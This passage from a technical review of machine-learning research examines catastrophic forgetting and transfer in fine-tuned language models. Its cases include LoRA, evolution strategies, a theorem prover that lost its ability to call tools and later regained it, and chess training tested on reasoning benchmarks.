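Biderman and colleagues (2024) state their main finding in their title, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. LoRA restricts each weight change to a small set of patterns, which limits both learning and forgetting. Tests by Prashant and colleagues partly support this. On the invented authors, LoRA learned almost as much as SFT and forgot less on average, but only by 2.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.7 for Llama-3-8B.

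There are also exceptions to the average. Qwen3-4B lost 6.9 points with LoRA and only 2.0 with SFT on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, it lost 16.4 points with LoRA and 13.9 with SFT. Training few weights therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. The change also depends on whether the adapter can alter the output embeddings, the weights that Han and colleagues protected by raising Adam's ε.

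### Extended pretraining

The starting model matters as well as the method. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pretraining continued. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks.

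Those saved copies also had different final learning rates, which could have affected the result. Springer and colleagues removed this problem by pretraining small models from scratch and lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. Models pretrained for longer performed better before the noise was added, but the noise damaged them more. Past a certain point, this extra damage was greater than the improvement from longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

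They explain this with a simple linear network that learns strong features of the data first and weaker ones later. Learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ,

where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.1, a feature of strength 0.05 raises this loss by at least 0.0025. The feature is useful in the undisturbed network, but too weak to make up for the additional damage that noise can do through it.

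The "catastrophic overtraining" that Springer and colleagues describe differs from over-training on chess. Its harm appears only when someone changes the weights after pretraining, whereas in an over-trained chess model the long chess training itself changes the weights and causes the harm. The two could combine, because a base model with very long pretraining may lose more English in the same chess run. The effect may depend heavily on model size, as the team did not see the decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

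### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train a model without calculating gradients. At each step, the program makes copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them on the task. It then moves the original weights towards those of the copies that scored well.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used evolutionary strategies to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model was close to its best Countdown score after about 200 steps, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of more general ability, continued to fall and ended about 10% below its highest point. Reinforcement learning on the same task caused no such decline.

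Abdi and colleagues attributed the loss of ability to weight changes that were about 1,000 times larger than with RL and affected nearly every weight. RL left about 95% of the weights effectively unchanged, but this difference in how many weights changed may be an effect of rounding. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their RL updates looked sparse only because a low-precision number format rounded small changes away. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

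Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues found in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) that some of the forgetting can reverse. In one run, they trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown puzzles, and its accuracy on HellaSwag fell by 8 points over the first 300 steps and then returned to its original level. The puzzles could not have retaught the model to choose plausible continuations, so it must have retained much of what it needed. But recovery was not reliable, and over three runs the average final change on HellaSwag was still −8.2 points, with a spread of 9.0.

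Their explanation is a random walk. Many changes to the weights have no effect on Countdown, so nothing in the training corrects them. In a simple model of the process, the expected squared distance from the starting weights after T steps is

α²Td / N,

where α is the step size, d is the number of weights and N is the number of noisy copies. Raising N from 30 to 128 should cut the typical distance by about half, and it did. The average change on other tasks improved from −5.2 points to −0.6. Pulling the weights back towards their original values with only 30 copies improved it to −1.0 and reduced the gain on Countdown by just 1.5 points. The same kind of pull had preserved internal features in the grammar experiments.

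These results also do not fit the KL rule. On Countdown, RL changed the model's outputs much more than evolution strategies did, yet it caused less forgetting than evolution strategies with 30 copies. A random walk in the weights can change outputs on other tasks without changing them on the new task, and a measurement on the new task cannot detect this. The rule may therefore work for comparing RL with SFT but fail when noise causes the forgetting, which might happen late in an over-trained run. The distance the weights move is also a poor guide to forgetting. With 256 copies, evolution strategies still moved the weights more than ten times as far as RL did, but average performance on other tasks did not fall.

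RL does not always prevent forgetting either. When Schweighofer and colleagues trained on logical reasoning problems instead, RL caused considerable forgetting, mainly in arithmetic, despite a KL penalty. Outside language, *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) reports severe forgetting when evolution strategies train simulated walking machines on one task after another, and replay reduces it there too.

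### Why one chess model might lose English and another keep it

If both models began with good English, the most likely explanation is the amount of English in the chess training data. ChessGPT's data included books and forum posts, and C1-4B's included written solutions, so both models were still trained to predict many ordinary words. A model like ChessLLM, trained on positions and bare moves, did not have this text to help preserve its English. Replay experiments suggest that even 1% of ordinary text could make a large difference, so two chess datasets could have very different effects.

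The training method could matter too, but RL's advantage depends on the task. If a model must output a single move and only one move earns the reward, RL and SFT have the same target. RL can stay closer to the original model when many answers are acceptable, as when C1-4B writes out its reasoning before choosing a move. RL also needs some correct answers to learn from. The Qwen model behind C1-4B solved almost no puzzles at first, so its developers began with SFT, and much of the forgetting could happen at that stage.

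Two models trained on identical games could retain different amounts of general language ability if their learning rates or run lengths differed. Stopping when the chess loss levelled off would avoid most of the risk, since thousands more steps at a high learning rate would do more damage and improve the chess only a little. The same run would probably do more damage to a small base model, or to one with very extended pretraining. LoRA might reduce the damage somewhat.

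The mixed-data run in the experiment proposed earlier would test the leading explanation. The replay results suggest that 1% ordinary text may be enough for that run, instead of 10%.

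## Released specialist models that lost general abilities

Developers of a released specialist model choose its data, training method and stopping point together, usually to get the best results in one domain. Outsiders can still compare the specialist with the general model it came from. One such comparison found a severe loss of general abilities in Goedel-Prover-V2, a family of open models that prove mathematical theorems.

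### A theorem prover that stopped calling tools

Goedel-Prover-V2 writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), which describes a larger system built around the model, the version with 32 billion weights proved 88.1% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, with 32 attempts at each. A version with 8 billion weights did better than a rival about 80 times its size.

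*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) examines what this specialisation did to tool calling. A tool call is a piece of structured text that asks other software to do something. Suppose a prompt describes a weather function that takes the name of a city, and the user asks about the weather in Paris. The model should write something like

{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}.

To call a function, the model has to choose the right one, fill in its arguments and write the call in a format that a program can read. The software around the model detects the call, runs the function and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

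The test was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, assembled it from functions that experts selected and others that users contributed. The scoring program converts each call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name and arguments. The name and arguments must match exactly and the format must be valid, as RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* explains, so a correct answer in ordinary prose scores zero.

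Qwen3-32B is the general model from which the 32-billion-weight prover was trained. After SFT on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, its score fell from 89.4% to 4.6% on the expert-selected functions and from 81.9% to 6.1% on the user-contributed ones. Explicit instructions to use tools did not prevent the failure. Two other scores in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* suggest that the model mostly failed by not calling any function.

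After the mathematical training, the share of questions on which the model made a function call fell from 94% to 6% on a small set where a call was appropriate. On questions where no available function was relevant, and the right response was to make no call, its accuracy rose from 80.0% to 95.8%. A model that never made a call would score 100% on these questions, so the rise is a by-product of the collapse in calling and does not show better judgement.

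These results come from versions saved during development, and the public release may behave differently. Featherless' *awakening-goedel-v2-32b-sft* (2026), a model description from a company that hosts open models, identifies the model as "checkpoint-4000" and lists about 860,000 training examples, less than half the number in the paper. This may be because this copy had not yet gone through the whole dataset.

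The researchers also tested a version that had gone through RL after SFT. It scored 18.1%, so it had either regained a little tool use or never lost as much. Featherless' *awakening-goedel-v2-32b-rl* (2026) describes this version as an internal model with averaged weights, distinct from the public Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. Averaging in a model with better tool use could have raised the score even without RL.

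### Recovery after 100 examples

The researchers next fine-tuned the specialist on examples of searching for theorems. The only tool in these examples takes a query in ordinary English and searches Mathlib, a large library of theorems proved in Lean. In one example, the task is to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be simplified for any natural number n. The model works for a while, then calls the tool. One of the results is a theorem that two numbers x and y have no common factor if yb = xa + 1 for some a and b. Since 3(14n + 3) = 2(21n + 4) + 1, the theorem completes the proof.

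The table gives scores in per cent after fine-tuning on different numbers of these examples. The second-to-last row is the average over four kinds of multi-turn task, in which the model must make calls over several exchanges. The last row is the average over three kinds of memory task, in which it must store and retrieve information.

| Test | Qwen3-32B | Specialist | +100 examples | +1,000 | +18,000 | +120,000 |
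|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn calls, expert-selected functions | 89.4 | 4.6 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 80.2 | 77.2 |
| Making no call when no function is relevant | 80.0 | 95.8 | 21.7 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 67.1 |
| Multi-turn tasks | 46.4 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 12.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Memory tasks | 25.8 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 100 examples, the model recovered to 94% of Qwen3-32B's score on single-turn calls, and the RL version recovered to 85.8%. The number of examples understates the amount of training. Featherless' *awakening-rl-replay100* (2026) reports that the RL version went through the examples 128 times, for a total of 12,800 presentations.

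The recovery was also incomplete. After the 100 examples, the model made a call on 78% of the questions where no function was relevant. Every training example included a search, so none taught the model when not to make a call. With more Lean examples, it made fewer of these unneeded calls, but probably because it was making fewer calls of every kind, not because it had learned when to refrain. On questions where a call was appropriate, it made one 100% of the time with 100 examples and 75% of the time with 120,000.

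Performance on multi-turn tasks recovered much less. On the ordinary multi-turn tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 63.5%, the specialist 0% and the retrained model 17.5%. Small errors adding up over a long task are unlikely to explain the whole gap between Qwen3-32B and the retrained model. If each call succeeded or failed independently at the single-turn rates, a task would need about 20 calls to produce a gap that large.

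Theorem-proving scores changed little. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level problems, the share that the model proved within 32 attempts rose from 21.5% to 25.8% (from 40 problems to 48), while most miniF2F scores fell slightly. At least some of the ProofNet gain probably came from the search tool. For 36 of the 48 solved problems, a successful proof used a theorem that the specialist had never named in any of its attempts without the tool, though it might have been able to prove some of these problems another way.

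The model could therefore regain most of its single-turn tool use while keeping nearly all of its skill in Lean. This suggests that one network can have both abilities and that the collapse was an avoidable effect of the training data.

The same work later appeared at COLM 2026, a language-model conference, as *Minimal Agentic Replay Recovers Tool Use in Formal-Math Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Featherless' *awakening-sft-replay100* (2026) names this paper and gives the same score of 83.8 for the model retrained on 100 examples. In the paper's title, "replay" means a short round of training on new Lean examples after specialisation, whereas the replay experiments described earlier mixed old data into the narrow training.

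### Does fast relearning show that the ability survived?

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* concludes that the mathematical training suppressed tool use without destroying it. The argument is that a model could not have learned so much from 100 examples unless most of the ability was already there. How convincing this is depends on how fast a model without the ability would learn. Bayes' rule makes the dependence explicit:

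P(survived | fast) / P(erased | fast) = [P(fast | survived) / P(fast | erased)] × [P(survived) / P(erased)].

Suppose a model that still has the ability always recovers quickly. If a model without it would learn just as quickly half the time, quick recovery only doubles the odds that the ability survived. If such a model would learn that quickly one time in a hundred, quick recovery multiplies the odds by 100.

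Estimating that chance would require a control, which the paper does not report. The control would be a similar model that had never learned to use tools, trained on the same Lean proofs and then on the same 100 examples. If it also reached about 80%, the fast recovery would be little evidence of what the specialist had kept. If it stayed near 10%, that would be strong evidence for suppression.

One reason may be that this control is hard to build. Web text contains a lot of code and structured data, so a developer would have to filter the pretraining data to get a large model that had never been trained on anything like a tool call. Luo and colleagues could include such a control in their French experiment because their model was small.

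The paper offers only indirect evidence instead of a control. It argues that if tool use had been erased, recovery would have grown linearly with the number of examples, but it had already levelled off at 100. This is weak evidence, because a model can also learn a simple new format quickly and then gain little from further examples. The paper also cites the LIMA hypothesis (Zhou et al., 2023) that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a small, carefully chosen set of examples to learn how to present it. If that is right, a model that had never used tools might also learn to call them from a few examples.

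The transfer to unfamiliar tools is better evidence. The Lean examples offered one tool with one argument, a text query. Some of the Berkeley questions require the model to choose among several functions and make several calls in one reply. Accuracy on these questions rose from 1.5% to 81.5%. Practice with a single search tool could hardly have taught the model all of this, so it must have drawn on something it already had.

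The model may still have drawn on abilities more general than tool use. A model that can understand a function's description and write code might be able to produce a correct call once it has learned that a call is wanted. The formats were also more alike than the paper suggests. It contrasts the XML-style calls in the Lean examples with the JSON-based calls in the test, but the Lean calls also contain a JSON object, with the same name and arguments fields, inside XML tags.

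The paper's remaining evidence comes from interpolating between two models' weights. As the mixing ratio changed, the mixed models began to mention tools well before they could call them correctly. This fits the idea that tool use has separate parts that return at different points. But each mixed model contains information from both originals, so these results cannot show what the specialist had kept on its own.

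The specialist probably kept most of what it needed to select functions and fill in their arguments. Whether it kept its multi-turn ability is much less clear. That ability recovered poorly, either because training had erased it or because theorem-search examples were the wrong way to restore it. A failed repair is weak evidence of erasure, as with Han and colleagues' attempt to repair output embeddings. A better test would retrain the specialist and a control on a few general multi-turn examples and compare their progress. The answer also matters for safety, since a developer who tries to train away a dangerous ability may only hide it.

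### Specialists that lost much less

Goedel-Prover-V2 is not typical of released specialists. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks, comparing each model with its version before that training. It found far less forgetting than earlier research had suggested.

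They tracked individual questions because an average can hide losses. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before specialisation and 70 afterwards. It might have lost 10 answers and gained none, or lost 20 and gained 10. Some of these changes are also luck, because a model can guess on multiple-choice questions. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that would go from right to wrong by chance as

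F_chance = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_after),

where a is the share of correct answers and k is the number of options. The first factor estimates how many of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. With four options, F_chance in this example is 0.067 × 0.30 = 0.02, so if the model lost 20 answers, the adjusted forgetting is 18%.

The models tested included Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Qwen's developers made by continuing to pretrain general models on very large collections of code or mathematics. Forgetting was low to moderate and affected all kinds of knowledge. It was significantly greater in the mathematics models than in the coding models, and slightly less in larger models than in smaller ones. Specialisation rarely improved performance on tasks outside the domain.

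The coding models showed a mild version of the behaviour in the chess anecdote. Asked "Who was the president of the US?", a coding model might answer and then continue with computer code, sometimes containing another answer. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem, which suggests that the model still had the knowledge but had become worse at following the format of the question. In the main tests, base models received such examples to teach them the answer format, so a person typing a plain question might see more failures than the scores imply. Harmon and colleagues also point out that their measure can count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but fails to express it.

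Some released models lost more general ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was further trained to reason and follow instructions, forgot a substantial amount in many areas. Other models trained from a base model to reason generally forgot little, but their losses were moderate in general knowledge and large on questions about culture.

The studies measured different things, so they don't show that continued pretraining on code is many times safer than SFT on Lean proofs. A multiple-choice question gives the model the possible answers, while a tool call requires it to produce an exact structure that may never appear in its new training data. Goedel-Prover-V2 might have kept most of its knowledge of history, and a coding model that does well on history questions might fail at tool calls.

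Researchers who do the specialised training themselves can make cleaner comparisons. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) continued the pretraining of several general models on text about software engineering. The models that predict the next token, like those in the rest of this report, gained 2.0% on average on a test of general language understanding. Encoders, which process a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next token, mostly got worse. ModernBERT large, an encoder, had a slight gain after 2.9 billion tokens of training but a large loss after 3.3 billion, a change that nobody could detect by testing only one of the two versions.

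*CapTrack* (2026) covers law and medicine, again with models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. Performance on the legal and medical tests generally improved or stayed competitive, so failed training would not explain losses elsewhere. The researchers also trained models on a general mixture of instructions and compared their forgetting with that of models trained on legal data. This helps separate the effect of legal text from the effect of any further training, which is not possible when comparing only a released specialist with its base model.

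### How developers' choices affect the comparison

Released models differ in many ways at once. Qwen2.5-Math may have forgotten more than Qwen2.5-Coder because mathematics is further from everyday language, but they were also trained on different datasets. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting in released reasoning models whether the developers had used SFT or RL, so they analysed both groups together. Shenfeld and colleagues found a large difference in forgetting between SFT and RL when they held the starting model and the task fixed. The observations of released models don't overturn that result because too many other things varied, but they suggest that other choices can affect forgetting more than the training method does in practice.

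Developers also choose which models to release. A team building a coding assistant has good reason to check that it can still hold a conversation, and can add general text, stop training earlier or abandon a version that fails. The Goedel team had less reason to check, because it needed correct proofs and the model could write those without tools. Released specialists may therefore understate the damage narrow training does when nobody checks for it. Published reports are biased the other way, because a dramatic collapse is more likely to be written up than a model that still works. The share of released specialists with serious losses is thus a poor estimate of how often narrow training causes them.

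The final weights also don't show when the loss happened. Tool use in Goedel-Prover-V2 might have collapsed within the first few thousand proofs, as Luo and colleagues' model stopped writing French within 100 steps, or it might have declined slowly after theorem proving had stopped improving. Only the slow decline would be an effect of over-training. The name "checkpoint-4000" suggests that the developers saved copies during training. If they still have the earlier ones, they could run the tool-calling test and a Lean test on each to find out which happened.

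## Transfer tests: what chess training improves and what it does not

Narrow training can improve abilities it did not target, as well as damage them. Researchers test how far the benefit extends by giving a trained model tasks that are less and less like its training data. For a chess model, the most similar tasks are other kinds of chess, while logic puzzles, mathematics and reading are much less similar.

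### From games to puzzles

A model trained on a lot of chess can still fail at a chess task that looks almost the same as the one it trained on. *Generalization or Memorization?* compares three versions of KinGPT, the small chess model with 25 million weights. All three learned from examples in the same format, a position written as a FEN string followed by the best move. The Woodpecker version used puzzle positions from Lichess, Beaver used positions from games that Stockfish played against weakened copies of itself, and Chimera used both.

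The test consisted of 300 puzzles in which one side can force checkmate within three moves, with 600 positions in total. The number of passes in the table is an estimate that assumes about 75 characters per example.

| Version | Distinct positions | Characters of training | Passes over the data | Best move found | Legal move given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker (puzzles) | 13,341,057 | 500 billion | about 500 | 81.7% | 98.5% |
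| Beaver (engine games) | 54,681 | 25 billion | about 6,000 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Chimera (both) | 13,395,738 | 500 billion | about 500 | 84.6% | 99.5% |

The comparison can't establish whether skill learned from games transfers to puzzles, because Beaver differed from Woodpecker in several ways that could each explain the result. It had a different kind of data, 244 times fewer positions, a twentieth of the training and about 12 times as much repetition. The paper also gives no score for Beaver on new positions from engine games. Since Beaver usually failed to produce even a legal move, it may never have learned chess well enough to have anything to transfer. Training another copy on 54,681 randomly chosen puzzle positions, for the same 25 billion characters, would show how much the kind of data mattered.

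Other evidence suggests that a model can learn to solve puzzles by training on enough games. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes chess-only models with 5 million to 1 billion weights, trained on human games from Lichess. The runs used between 200 million and 52 billion tokens, at four tokens per move, and there were enough games that no model had to see one twice. At every model size, puzzle scores kept improving as the models trained on more games, before any of them had trained on puzzles. These models received the moves of the whole game instead of a single position, so the experiment isn't a direct correction of Beaver's. But it makes it unlikely that Beaver failed because games don't teach puzzle-solving.

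Chimera also did better than C1-4B, the model with 4 billion weights that explains its moves in English. Across 20 kinds of puzzle, Chimera found the best first move 70.3% of the time and C1-4B 53.6%. The size of this gap is uncertain because the models were tested on different samples of puzzles and Chimera also got credit for alternative solutions in checkmate positions. In addition, C1-4B's developers report its average as 48.1%. Even so, a model 160 times smaller and useful only for chess puzzles performed at least comparably, so we can tell very little from a puzzle score about how general a model is.

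A developer can also improve a general model's chess without training it. RedPajama-3B, the model from which Feng and colleagues made ChessGPT, found the best move in 1.2% of the mate positions, and in 2.0% when given ten attempts. When a checking program rejected illegal or weak moves and listed the remaining legal ones, it reached 21.2% with ten attempts. ChessGPT-Base scored 27.9% in a single attempt. Much of the skill in the checked version comes from the checker, which uses Stockfish, but the language model's English is unaffected because its weights don't change.

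### Unfamiliar positions

Chess-GPT (unrelated to ChessGPT), an early model trained only on game records, shows how a failure of transfer can be misleading. Karvonen trained it to predict the next character in Lichess games (*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, 2024). The larger, 50-million-weight version won about 70% of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting, but only 17% when each game began with 20 random moves.

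Chess-GPT learned to predict what the players in a game would do next, and players who open with 20 random moves are probably bad at chess. Karvonen therefore suspected that the model played worse in these games because it was correctly predicting bad moves, rather than because it had memorised common patterns and could not play well without them.

To test this, Karvonen used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to estimate whether the player with the white pieces was weak or strong. The probe was right 90.5% of the time in ordinary games. In games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of the players as weak. Karvonen then averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak players, and added the difference to the model's activity during play.

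| Model and opening | Win rate without the change | Win rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million weights, normal opening | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| 50 million weights, random opening | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| 25 million weights, normal opening | 49.6% | 54.8% |
| 25 million weights, random opening | 15.7% | 31.3% |

Adding this activity reversed half of the drop in the larger model. The added activity was the same in every game, so it could not have contained the right move for any particular position. The model must already have had the skill to find better moves, so this is a case of suppression within chess. The result also fits Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's account of task inference. The other half of the drop might reflect a real limit of the model, or the intervention might be too crude to reverse it.

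When Karvonen also deleted a piece from the real board, only 41% of the larger model's moves were legal. Deleting the piece from the model's internal record of the board as well raised this to 92%. So the model was tracking where the pieces stood and using this to choose moves, not just matching familiar sequences.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a larger specialist model more systematically. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights on about 526 million positions, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. Before training, they removed every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and every position in which one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on the kinds of position they had removed.

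They also used starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, and artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and four rooks.

| Test positions | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
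| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The rules transferred very well. In the unusual puzzles, the model made four illegal moves, all involving a pinned piece, which can't move without exposing its own king to capture. Skill is harder to judge from this table, because a good move is more likely to differ from Stockfish's first choice in an opening position, which has many good moves, than in a puzzle, which usually has one. In the Chess960 starting positions, the model's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time.

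Whole games are a clearer test. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between their model and Stockfish at five weak settings, levels 0 to 4. In standard chess the model finished above level 2 and slightly below level 3. In Chess960 it finished just below level 1, although 99.4% of its moves were legal. Against people and other programs on Lichess, its ratings in the two variants were almost identical, 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that Chess960 weakens both the model and human players, who also rely on memorised openings, whereas Stockfish calculates in the same way from any position.

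The model did worst at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything White has. It came last in that tournament but won 76 of its 250 games as Black, even though Black's goal did not appear in its training data. Its knowledge of how pieces move carried over to new situations much better than its judgement about which moves to make.

General language models decline more steeply on unfamiliar boards. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave such models 500 positions of each of three kinds. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second kind came from playing 20 random half-moves (single turns by one player) and discarding any position in the database. The least familiar had both kings and up to ten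 other pieces per side on random squares.

With little or no reasoning before the answer, Gemini 3 Flash gave an illegal move in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of those after random half-moves and 51.6% of those with random squares. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. The rules are the same in every position, so Pleiss and colleagues treat the rise in illegal moves as their strongest evidence that the models depend on familiar patterns. The illegal moves include those written in invalid notation, which made up 14.4% of all Claude's answers. The overall pattern also held when the researchers scored a second notation that each model had supplied.

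Reasoning at moderate length cut GPT-5's average loss per move by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% in random ones. Loss was measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and an illegal move counted as the maximum loss of 1,000. The researchers take the smaller percentage as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. But the same percentages imply an absolute improvement of about 550 centipawns in the random positions and only about 40 in the familiar ones, where there was little left to improve. This does not look like a failure to reason about new positions. The models tested are also out of date.

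The specialist made legal moves 90.2% of the time on its strangest boards, far more often than the general models did on random ones. This comparison is rough because the boards and the question format differ. Still, narrow training does not always produce brittle skill. A specialist trained on hundreds of millions of varied examples can generalise widely within its domain while having no ability outside it.

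### From chess to logic, mathematics and reading

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a rare case in which researchers trained a language model on chess and then tested it on ordinary text. They started with Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion weights. They used SFT, first on conversations about chess from Feng and colleagues' data, then on reasoning from games between language models. Finally, they used RL, with rewards based on Stockfish's analysis of the model's moves.

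The external tests included ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, and AIME 2025, which has 30 competition mathematics problems. CruxEval tests whether a model can work out what a piece of code does, and DROP tests reading comprehension. The last two rows of the table are controls that replace chess RL with RL on mathematics problems.

| Training | ZebraLogic | AIME 2025 | CruxEval | DROP |
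|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 25.9 | 18.6 | 73.3 | 85.2 |
| Chess SFT | 30.4 | 15.4 | 68.0 | 82.8 |
| Chess SFT, then chess RL | 48.0 | 19.3 | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| Chess SFT, then mathematics RL | 42.4 | 19.7 | 73.3 | 84.1 |
| Mathematics RL only | 28.0 | 21.3 | 77.5 | 85.5 |

DROP is the closest of these tests to the chess anecdote, because it requires the model to read English passages unrelated to chess. The fully trained chess model lost only 1.6 points on it. Its losses on CruxEval and on BigCodeBench, a programming test, were about as small. Most of the decline happened during SFT, including a drop of 5.3 points on CruxEval, and RL then reversed much of it.

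Accuracy on ZebraLogic rose for puzzles of every size, and from 12.1% to 55.4% on medium-sized ones. The controls suggest that chess SFT made the model much more responsive to later RL, and that this mattered more than the subject of the RL. After chess SFT, chess RL added 17.6 points and mathematics RL added 12.0. Without chess SFT, the same mathematics RL added only 2.1.

The gain may not have come from chess itself. The second round of SFT used reasoning from games between language models, so it could have taught Qwen3-8B to write longer and more orderly solutions. Liu and colleagues report that the trained model worked through logic puzzles in more steps and checked its answers at the end. They ran all these tests with Qwen3-8B's built-in thinking mode turned off, so part of the gain could be a substitute for what the original model already did with it on. The paper lacks two controls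 that would help to settle this: SFT on similar reasoning about another subject, and chess RL without chess SFT.

The model was also poor at chess puzzles, which makes it doubtful that chess knowledge produced the gain. It solved 3.4% of them, and only 10.5% when the prompt listed the legal moves.

The improvement in mathematics is too small to mean much. The AIME 2025 score rose by 0.7 points, about a fifth of one problem, and mathematics RL without chess raised it more. The claim that mixing chess into RL helps with coding is also weak. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, RL on mathematics and code gave a score of 28.2, and adding chess raised it to 30.5. The published scores fit a test of 131 problems, which would make the difference three problems.

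### Training on other games and puzzles

Other games give similar results, with clear gains on some reasoning tests and little or no gain on others. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train Qwen3.5-4B on 100 simple games, shown as grids of text symbols, then tested it on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of short reasoning tasks. The original model answered 56.0% correctly, and the game-trained model 63.5%. A version trained on 100 mathematics problems reached 62.3%, and one trained on 100 coding problems reached 59.0%.

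Training on games therefore beat training on mathematics by 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for the choice of test problems but not for random variation between training runs, so another run of each method might reverse the order. The mathematics version was also at a disadvantage because it had only 100 problems. With 32 groups of attempts per update and 100 updates, it would have returned to each problem about 32 times, whereas a game can generate new levels. The evidence for a gain over the original model is much stronger than the evidence for a gain over mathematics training.

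Reasoning Gym also includes games, and the game-trained model did best in that category, so some of the transfer was to similar tasks. It also did best on algebra and graph problems, which is more surprising. The changes were inconclusive on two more demanding sets of tests, competition mathematics from MathArena and real software repairs from SWE-bench. Creus Castanyer and colleagues put these results in an appendix, but they are as informative as the headline figure because they show that a model can get better at short puzzles with definite answers without getting measurably better at long, difficult work.

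Another experiment did find gains on hard mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights whose only training after pretraining was SFT and RL on constraint puzzles, in which each clue rules out some possible answers. The model became more likely to solve difficult mathematics problems within a given number of attempts. The puzzles contained no mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any, but they may have made it better at using mathematics it had learned in pretraining.

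The choice of game also seems to matter. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), RL on simple visual games improved a model's performance on mathematics questions with pictures, and RL transferred better than SFT. A game about rotating objects helped with questions about angles and lengths, so the benefit depended partly on how much the game resembled the test. Training on both that game and Snake improved every category of question.

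### Why chess can narrow one model and help another

Different kinds of chess training data have very different effects on a language model. If the model outputs only a move, such as "Nf3", the loss does not depend on whether it can write a sentence or follow an argument. If it writes out its reasoning before it moves, training also changes how it reasons in words, and it can use the same words on a logic puzzle.

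Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the form of RL used in ChessArena, shows how this can happen. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r is its reward. Training then makes every token in an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose the model writes eight answers about a chess position, and two of them end in the right move and earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If both right answers and one wrong answer check the opponent's best reply, the total push on checking is 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 = 2.88, so the model will check more often. If all eight answers had checked it, the pushes would have cancelled out.

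Checking an answer before giving it is useful in many subjects, and a model that picks up this habit from chess may apply it to a puzzle about houses. But chess training also rewards habits that only work in chess, such as looking at captures first. *Stratagem* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of training on games with rewards only for the final result, because a general method and a trick earn the same reward when they lead to the same result. It adds a reward for abstract reasoning that isn't tied to the game. The paper reports substantial gains in mathematics, general reasoning and coding, with the largest in competition mathematics.

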